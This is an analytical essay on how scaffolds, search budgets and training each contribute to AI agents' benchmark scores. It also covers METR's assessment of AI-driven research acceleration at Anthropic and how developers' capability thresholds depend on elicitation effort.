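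The researchers suggest that training models for agentic coding has replaced what scaffolds used to supply. The contrast between GLM and Gemma fits this, but the two differ in much more than their agent training. DeepSeek's V4 models are better evidence, since they gained more from direct access to a computer than their earlier Preview versions did. The researchers may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the competing agents, although they fixed bugs in the competing agents' code.

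These results are consistent with MARS's 18-point lead over AIRA-dojo's agent, because that agent is another search scaffold. The lead doesn't show whether MARS would beat a plain session. Malena was also tested on a single GPU, where a population of parallel workers helps least.

### SandMLE

A direct test of whether a model has internalised search is to compare it before and after training, ideally under several scaffolds. Reinforcement learning on real contests is very slow because each run trains predictors on large data sets. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this delay in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* with SandMLE, a set of 848 small artificial tasks.

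Language models wrote the new tasks, starting from 60 MLE-bench tasks outside the Lite set. For example, they turned a contest on recognising animals into a task on classifying road damage in blurred images. Each new task has only 50 to 200 examples, whose labels follow a hidden rule plus noise. Programs ran in 14 seconds on average, compared with 196 on the original tasks.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, using four runs per task and up to 20 turns per run. The reward gave up to 0.1 for the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and further amounts for passing the median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds, up to a total of 1. Training with this reward raised the 30-billion-parameter model's medal rate from 13.6% to 27.3%. When the model earned a reward only for format and gold, the rate stayed at 13.6%.

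During training, the models used ReAct, a simple loop of thinking and acting. The researchers then tested the two larger models with ReAct and with two scaffolds not used in training. The test was MLE-bench Lite, which has 22 contests, so each medal is worth 4.5 percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Before | After | Extra medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | ReAct (used in training) | 18.2% | 22.7% | 1 |
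| 14B | AIDE | 27.3% | 31.8% | 1 |
| 14B | AIRA | 9.1% | 22.7% | 3 |
| 30B | ReAct (used in training) | 13.6% | 27.3% | 3 |
| 30B | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0 |
| 30B | AIRA | 18.2% | 27.3% | 2 |

The gains mostly transferred to unfamiliar scaffolds, where they averaged 6.8 points, compared with 9.1 under ReAct. These averages come from only six and four extra medals, respectively. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across scaffolds, although the 30B model's medal rate under AIDE did not change.

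Results were similarly uneven on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle tasks with a 100-point ranking score. Training raised the 30B model's score from 29.1 to 38.6 with the benchmark's own agent, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE. The 14B model gained 2.9 points with the benchmark's agent and 0.1 with AIDE. AIDE already directs the drafting and debugging, which may partly explain why training added less. It can't be the whole explanation, because AIRA directs them too and showed the largest gains on MLE-bench Lite.

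Imitation transferred much worse than SandMLE training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the 60 original tasks. With MLE-Dojo's own agent, the 30B model produced valid submissions on only 17.7% of tasks, down from 71.0% before fine-tuning. With SandMLE training instead, the figure was 83.9%. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned the form of the example runs as well as their content.

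The ReAct scores may not be comparable with ordinary MLE-bench results. The ReAct prompt told the agent to grade its submission with a scoring tool and keep refining it, whereas MLE-bench normally gives no score during a run.

### More ability or more frequent success

A model that succeeds more often in one attempt after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell which, researchers usually compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. The original model should catch up as k grows if training only made existing successes more frequent, but a gap should remain if training added ability.

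Zhou (2026) found in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the original model can overtake the trained one. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics three times, each with a different random seed, and sampled 256 answers per test problem.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
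| After training | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

Training raised the score by 14.9 points with one attempt but lowered it by 0.8 with 256 attempts (pass@256). All three trained models scored below the original at pass@256, but the difference is about the size of the variation between seeds, so the evidence that the gain disappears is much stronger than the evidence that it reverses. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose slightly, from 96.2 to 97.2.

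Zhou reports that pass@256 fell much more, by 39 points, on problems that the original model solved in less than 10% of single attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts. The total in the table hardly changed because these problems are only part of the test. However, the paper lists 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall, which is impossible if both counts cover the same problems.

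His explanation follows from how GRPO compares runs. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, so it can stop producing the rare solution before it has learned from it.

Zhou avoided this loss by holding the model close to its original behaviour on problems where none of the original model's eight samples had succeeded. Pass@1 then rose to 29.0 and pass@256 to 73.0. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, instead made training samples more varied by steering the model towards words such as "However" where it was uncertain. On three sets of competition problems, this gave the best or joint best pass@128 with both models and both training methods they tried. Part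 of the benefit may come from outside the model, because they first trained the steering component on another model's reasoning.

The main evidence for added ability comes from agents with tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to answer questions that require two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Before training, the model solved 77 of 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts. Afterwards it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Its single-attempt success rate fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. Together, these results reverse the usual pattern.

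Five gains and one loss are weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics questions without tools, where Zhai and colleagues found no effect of training, three questions switched in each direction. Failing 64 times also doesn't make a question unsolvable, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted the model towards strategies it already used, so whether training added ability depends on how ability is defined.

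Imitating a stronger model can improve the best results a model can achieve much more clearly, as it did for the small Nemotron model, which didn't have to find the solutions itself.

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, turned the difference between one attempt and several into training data. They picked out problems that a model missed in one attempt but solved at least once in eight, and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. On new problems, the change in pass@1 is exactly

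change = p(S) · κ(S) + p(U) · κ(U) − p(G) · ρ(G)

G is the set of problems the model already solved in one attempt, S the set it solved only with eight samples, and U the set it missed every time. Each p is the corresponding set's share of all problems, κ is the fraction of a set that training corrects, and ρ is the fraction of G that the model gets wrong after training.

On a test of logical reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 50.3% to 62.6% after training. Training on the same number of correctly answered problems chosen at random gave 60.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on how the problems were selected. For Llama and Mistral models, one answer after training was about as good as the best of two to four answers before it. Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved, because sampling eight answers instead of one solved only an additional 2% or so of its test problems. The product p(S) · κ(S)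 can't exceed p(S), so a model with a small gap between pass@1 and pass@8 has little to gain from absorbing search.

Training also corrected some test problems in U, though the model may already have been able to solve them despite missing them eight times. When Liu and colleagues chose harder training problems, using the answer key to include failures that search had missed, Llama's accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with their method, mainly because it no longer solved some problems it had solved before. The logic tests are multiple-choice with four options, so eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, and some of the "solved" problems were probably lucky guesses. But Qwen also gained 3.3 points on mathematics problems without answer options.

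Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts seems mainly to make existing successes more frequent, while training on outside solutions can extend the range of problems the model can solve. This distinction affects how to divide a gain between the model and the search. In Zhou's experiment, the interaction between training and drawing 256 samples was −15.7 points, which means that someone who already had a perfect checker and could make 256 attempts would have gained nothing from the training. In the Nemotron experiment, the interaction was positive.

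### MLE-World

Some systems put learned knowledge into the search without changing the model that writes the code. In MLE-World, Ko and colleagues trained a 4B-parameter model to predict what a program would print, including error messages and the validation score, without running it. They trained it on about 497,000 programs that AIDE had executed. On new programs for the same contests, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they prompted to do the same task.

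At each step, AIDE's language model writes four candidate programs, and the system uses their predicted outputs to choose among or combine them. It then runs the resulting program, or accepts the prediction without running it if the predictor is confident enough. It always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, so a prediction alone can't determine the final submission.

| Agent, 12 hours on each of 17 contests | Mean percentile rank | Hours spent running programs |
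|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 | 9.9 |
| Best version that runs every chosen program | 52.1 | 8.9 |
| Best version that skips some runs | 55.4 | 5.7 |

The first improvement, 6.7 points, is more than twice its standard error. The further gain from skipping runs is too small to distinguish from noise, but skipping them clearly reduced running time, by 30 to 40% across five versions. Another test suggests that the predicted output itself helps. Starting from the same 150 partly finished searches, one version that merges candidates reached a mean percentile rank of 20.6 with the predictions and 14.0 with the code alone.

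MLE-World is external search because the scaffold still generates and compares complete candidates. But part of the evaluation signal now comes from a predictor trained on half a million earlier runs. Counting the predictor as scaffold would credit the scaffold with the whole gain, although a trained model produced it. The 12-hour budget also excludes the compute used for those earlier runs. AIDE on its own had no access to them, and all 17 contests were in the predictor's training data. On three contests outside that data, the predictor's accuracy fell to 53.3%, which still beat the larger models. A fair account would list the predictor as a separate component and include its training compute.

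### Tests that separate internal from external search

To test how well a model directs its own search, a researcher can fix the total number of tokens and compare one run of a million tokens with ten runs of 100,000 each. If the long run wins, the model probably directs its own search better than independent attempts do, although in machine learning tasks a short run may not leave enough time to train a large network. The ten runs also need a selector, and a poor one would make external search look worse than it is, so the test should report both the selected result and the best one. Runs with equal token totals can also differ in cost. With GLM 5.2, Malena and the scaffold AiScientist read and wrote similar amounts of new text, but Malena's model use cost about six times as much ($12.12 versus $1.95) because Malena reread its growing history at every turn.

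Testing several levels of reasoning effort with several numbers of candidates, in every combination, shows whether one can replace the other. Zhai and colleagues built a similar grid from the number of attempts and the number of tool calls allowed in each. On the two-search questions, both the original and the trained model stopped improving after two rounds. Training had not taught the model to make longer chains of searches, and its small advantage came from using the same two searches better. Reasoning effort is harder to control than tool calls. A high-effort run may try several solutions internally, so one candidate may reflect more than one idea, and longer reasoning may make separate candidates more alike. The effect of the effort setting also depends on training, so it can mean different things in different models.

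Another test is to remove execution feedback. If a model can search internally, it should keep most of its score when it can't run code. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compared sessions with full access to a computer to a version in which the model wrote a whole program from a summary of the data and saw only error messages. Full access had the largest effect in the study. AIRA2 gained much less from its agentic operators, but its outer loop passed logs back to the model with or without them. Removing access also stops the model from inspecting the data and disables internal checks like the ones o3 learned. A large drop therefore shows that the model needs feedback, not that a scaffold was directing its search.

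One test is to move the trained model to an unfamiliar scaffold. SandMLE's gains under AIRA suggest that the models learned something more general than how to use ReAct. A small gain under a new scaffold is harder to interpret, because the scaffold may already supply the same search, or the model may make errors in its tool format. The share of valid submissions helps to identify format problems, as it did for the models that imitated Claude. The test also requires running the untrained model under both scaffolds, because otherwise a weak scaffold can look like a failure to transfer.

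High scores are hardest to interpret when a model was trained inside its developer's own scaffold. The model may have learned to search better, become familiar with that scaffold's commands, or both. If its score drops in another scaffold, the cause could be the unfamiliar commands or a worse scaffold. The cleanest test would be to run the model from before and after its agent training in both the developer's scaffold and an unfamiliar one of similar quality. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, because nobody else has the earlier weights.

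## Developers' tests and measurements of research speed

Developers could run tests that separate a closed model's contribution from its scaffold's, but the tests they publish are mainly for deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The results appear in a **system card**, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its abilities and risks. During 2026, Anthropic's case for its models' safety also came to depend on how fast the company's own research was going. Research speed depends on people and computing as well as on the model and scaffold, so the model's share is even harder to isolate.

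### Tests before release

A safety evaluator measuring the most a model can do needs the best available scaffold and the best of many runs, while someone comparing two models needs to give both the same scaffold and number of runs. One score can serve both purposes only if the developer also discloses the scaffold, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them and the budget. For example, OpenAI's score of 8% for GPT-5 on MLE-bench-30 applies only to the model running in OpenAI's own agent.

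Developers differ in how much they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model, including its capability tests, with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Google described some tests without giving the results, as did Anthropic in several places. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's for Mythos and Opus 4.7.

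Outside evaluators have less time and access than developers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 and tested it on five tasks. One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning.

Repeated attempts should help more on the speedrun than on written arguments, because anyone can time a training run, but picking the best of 20 arguments takes a person or another model, who may choose badly. Readers would therefore need to know how many attempts each model made to compare their speedrun results.

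METR used the tests to help assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated R&D there while Anthropic was developing the model. Task scores mainly help answer the first question, because they measure what the new model can do. Measurements of research speed help answer the second, but with a delay. The benchmark scores of Opus 5.5 partly reflect the help that earlier models gave its developers. If Opus 5.5 itself speeds up research, the effect will first appear in its successors' scores.

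### From task scores to research speed

Task scores become less informative once models pass nearly every task, as Claude Opus 4.6 does on RE-Bench. A developer can instead compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) rates its research ability as equal to or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1. These comparisons are reasonable and take little work, but they depend on the earlier model having been assessed correctly, and several slight improvements can add up to a large one.

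Anthropic also surveyed its employees, and its February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, used the results to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating R&D. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

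When nobody in a small survey says yes, that is weak evidence that few people would. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a researcher, the share of all employees who think so could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a large and careful survey would measure the model together with the company's internal tools and the staff's skill in using them. An employee who gets a better coding agent and a better model in the same month has no good way to tell which of them helped.

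METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A model that can't replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster. Measuring the pace of research directly would detect this speedup, which a test of whether the model can replace a researcher would miss.

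### How Anthropic estimates its pace

Anthropic concluded in September that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers. It also said that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

Anthropic also wrote that findings from external testing were consistent with this. METR's tests give that statement only limited support, because METR did not intend them to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

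The main public measure of pace is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Such an index assumes that a model's score depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a factor a for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

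The formula also shows why the index can't separate a better model from a better scaffold. The log-odds of the expected score are a(C − D). If a new scaffold raises them by a·S on every benchmark, they become a(C + S − D), as if the model's capability had risen from C to C + S. If a developer improves the scaffold with each release, that improvement shows up in the index as progress in the models. The developer can avoid this by testing every model under the same scaffold. S is then constant and drops out of the growth rate, unless the scaffold suits some models better than others.

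Benchmarks that have become too easy also measure progress poorly. When a(C − D) rises from 0 to 1, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%, but when it rises from 4 to 5, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. At that level, a few faulty questions can hide real progress or exaggerate it. Scores based on few benchmarks are also harder to compare. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic's models scored 154.1 (Opus 4.7), 155.5 (Opus 4.8) and 158.3 (Mythos Preview), but Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.8 figure from a subset of only 11 benchmarks. The 1.4-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may therefore mean little.

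An estimate of acceleration divides the index's recent growth rate by its earlier one. Over a short period, it is hard to tell from this ratio whether growth has sped up or the index has jumped once. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year, jumped an extra 9 points because of one unusually good model, and otherwise kept rising at 10 a year. It would gain 19 points in the year of the jump, 1.9 times the old rate. Over two years, it would gain 29 points instead of 20, and the ratio would fall to 1.45. This is one reason to ask whether an acceleration is sustained.

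Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the growth rate before or after. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in Anthropic's card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more.

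Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

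### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had seen the private figures because it spent eleven weeks investigating research speed at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so it relied heavily on data that Anthropic supplied.

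METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies with the data and the method:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth of AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
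| Growth of AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth of AECI with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

An acceleration of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% interval covers the statistical uncertainty of one analysis of the data. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the analysis, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

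The drop to 1.4 with other developers' models is the most important challenge to the main estimate. If both calculations had the same recent growth rate, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher in the one that includes all developers (1.9 / 1.4). METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them hides part of its progress. The index alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

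METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life".

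The 80% figure helps to reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's denial of an AI-attributable doubling. If the total pace is twice the earlier one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. With a total of 1.9, the AI-attributable figure is 1.72. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's part alone amounted to a doubling:

1 + 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 2

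METR and Anthropic could therefore both be right. But if the total speedup were 3, which METR would not find surprising, AI's part would be 2.6, well above a doubling, and if the total were 1.3, AI's part would be only 1.24. The 80% is itself a guess, so the evidence is much too imprecise to show whether AI's part at Anthropic is above or below 2.

METR's calculation does not divide AI's contribution between models and scaffolds. Better internal tools can help Anthropic's researchers build models faster, which METR would count as an effect of AI. The new models' benchmark scores can also rise because of better test scaffolds, and this would appear in the index as faster progress. The amount of computing behind each AI assistant matters too. Peter Wildeford, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as outside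 users do. If this loose estimate is even roughly right, outsiders could have exactly the same model and get much less research out of it.

The public version omits the evidence that could best narrow these questions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. The estimates of algorithmic progress would still have helped readers judge how much of the speed-up came from better training methods. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety research.

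Many observers had expected a smaller effect. For instance, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic did not reach that conclusion in its next system card, which came out within days of the assessment. The card covered Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate of 1.9 in objecting to Anthropic's decision not to treat the model as having crossed its second autonomy threshold. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that Anthropic gathers a good deal of data and then decides by impression, without specifying what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic could use the arithmetic above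 to defend its decision on the narrow question of an AI-attributable doubling. That would not answer the broader complaint, because a company that doesn't specify in advance how it will calculate AI's share can reach either answer from the same data.

### METR's randomised pilot

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning models to people at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

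With random assignment, skill should not differ systematically between the groups, which neither a survey nor a company's capability index can ensure. But the comparison isolates the model's effect only if both groups also had the same tools and limits. If the people with Fable 5 also had a better coding agent, the 1.8 would include the agent's contribution. With identical tools, it would measure how much the newer model helps people who use those tools, and the result might differ with another scaffold. A crossed design, which pairs each model with each scaffold, would measure both effects.

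Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show that tools can interfere with a model's work. In an exercise on biological risks, which Mowshowitz quotes from the model's card, teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to particular products and tool use, and not necessarily to the model. Even so, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. The same model might have looked even more useful with a better interface.

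A speed-up in hours can also look large when the difference in results is small. Suppose the people with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight. The people with Fable 5 would then have needed a lead of only two percentage points at 4.4 hours to produce a speed-up of 1.8. Full curves of both groups' results over time would show whether the newer model changed the final result or mainly got people to the same result sooner.

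The time measurement also counted only active human time. If Fable 5 could work for longer between instructions, its users might have saved hours of their own work while using more machine time. That is a real gain for a company with plenty of computing power and few researchers, but it comes partly from the additional computing.

The 1.8 from the pilot and the 1.9 from AECI are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The pilot compares two AI models on one task, with no group working without AI. AECI compares the rate of progress of a whole company in two periods. A faster researcher also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to run, and the other half goes 1.8 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

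1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8) ≈ 1.3

Optimising a script also suits AI unusually well, because the result can be measured within minutes or hours. Choosing which experiment to run next gives much slower feedback, so a model that helps greatly with optimising scripts may help less with choosing experiments.

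## What a capability threshold should measure

A developer's **capability threshold** is the benchmark score or research speed at which it decides a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers mostly compare a model with their thresholds before release. Scaffolds keep improving and budgets keep growing afterwards, so a model that tested below the threshold can reach it months later with the same weights.

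### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated research that either of two findings would cross. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects double the earlier rate, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally amount to a ninefold scale-up in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold a year.

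The current version of Anthropic's policy sets no minimum level of elicitation. The first version, from 2023, required using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. The current version commits Anthropic to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations in regular Risk Reports.

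OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. Either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, would count as evidence of this.

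OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about elicitation. Its evaluators use the "best presently-available scaffolds", the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment.

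The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable scaffolding so that the results also apply to the systems people are likely to build with those models.

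The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their evaluators must be as skilled as realistic misusers, use scaffolds and tools that match those of expected use, and have enough computing for long, parallel and repeated runs. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI.

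None of the four documents specifies a search budget for the test in attempts, GPU-hours or dollars, so two evaluators could follow the same rule and get very different scores.

### One model on both sides of a line

Suppose a threshold sat at the 75th percentile of MLE-bench-30. Nobody uses this line, and doing well in Kaggle contests isn't dangerous in itself, but the example has the advantage of real scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with the same Gemini 3.0 weights on several budgets:

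| Budget per contest | GPU-hours | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for 24 hours | 24 | 56.8 |
| Eight GPUs for 24 hours | 192 | 71.8 |
| Four GPUs for 72 hours | 288 | 76.5 |
| Eight GPUs for 72 hours | 576 | 76.0 |

An evaluator who tested the model on one GPU for a day would have found it 18 points below the threshold and cleared it. Anyone with eight GPUs and three days could then have raised its score above the threshold without any retraining.

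The scores at 72 hours have a standard error of 3.4 points, so neither is clearly above 75. If the errors are normally distributed, a score of 76.0 means there is roughly a 60% chance that the true value is above 75. But scores at the two budgets differ by about 19 points, far more than the noise, and some thresholds would fall well inside that gap.

The compute budget also determines whether the test separates two models. With eight GPUs for 24 hours, Gemini 3.0 stays below the threshold and Gemini 3.1 exceeds it, scoring 81.5. With one GPU, AIRA2's fitted formula gives Gemini 3.1 a score of about 69, so both models would have stayed below the threshold.

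### A fixed simple scaffold at pass@1

The simplest remedy is to keep the scaffold fixed, giving every model the same plain loop, tools and budget, and one attempt per task. If scores then rise from one release to the next, the model is the likely cause. The test is inexpensive, outsiders can repeat it, and a developer can't influence the result by putting less work into the scaffold. There is also some evidence that this is enough to rank models. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the agents' ranking stayed stable when scaffolds changed, although their exact scores became harder to predict.

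However, a threshold is an exact score, and a fixed scaffold gets exact scores wrong. In the AIRA2 example, the one-GPU test would give about 57 no matter what score other people reached with the same model. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. An evaluator with a 50% threshold would have found that the model crossed it only with high elicitation.

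Lowering the threshold on the fixed test would account for strong scaffolds only if they helped every model by about the same amount. If they usually added 20 points, for example, a threshold of 75 would become 55. But in Starace's experiment, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to as much as 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, so a correction that suits one model would be far too small or too large for another. The fixed test is better used as an alarm that prompts a fuller test than as the threshold itself.

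A more extreme version of this idea removes the scaffold altogether. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

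perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(i))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. No scaffold can change perplexity, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity could miss much of the ability that a research threshold is meant to measure.

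### The strongest elicitation plus a margin

The case for maximum elicitation is that a thief who has stolen a model's weights will not use the evaluator's standard scaffold. If the purpose is to know the worst that could happen, evaluators should use the best scaffold they can find or build, give it plenty of compute, and add a margin for what others will discover later. OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both take roughly this approach.

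It is hard to decide when to stop adding compute and improving the scaffold. After eight GPUs for 72 hours, an evaluator could try 16 GPUs for a week, and after AIRA2 there will be another scaffold. The cost also rises quickly. Three runs on each of the 30 contests take 2,160 GPU-hours on the smallest budget in the table and 51,840 on the largest, or about $6,500 and $156,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, before paying for the model's tokens. Staff time is also limited. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and did lighter work on the rest.

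Stopping when the score levels off is unreliable, because the plateau may come from the search method rather than the model. AIRA2 without evolution had nearly levelled off at 65 by 72 hours, while the full version reached 76.0 with the same model and GPUs.

A cost limit is a better stopping rule, and two of the frameworks already include one. Anthropic counts a model as a substitute for its researchers only within a factor of five of competitive cost, and Google DeepMind looks for roughly comparable cost. If a human team would do a job for $10,000, an agent could spend up to $50,000 and still meet Anthropic's limit, so evaluators would have a reason to stop there. A cost limit works less well for weapons or cyberattacks, where an attacker may pay far more than the job would normally cost. The amount of computation it allows also rises whenever computing becomes cheaper.

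Maximum elicitation also makes models harder to compare over time, because evaluators' methods improve along with the models. Running the same simple test on every model, in addition to the maximum-elicitation test, would solve this with little extra work.

### A curve of performance against budget

An evaluator can test several budgets and publish the curve instead of arguing about which budget is right. AIRA2 shows what such a curve would look like. The table uses Hambardzumyan and colleagues' fitted formula and assumes the best split of each budget between workers and hours.

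| GPU-hours per contest | Gemini 3.0 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
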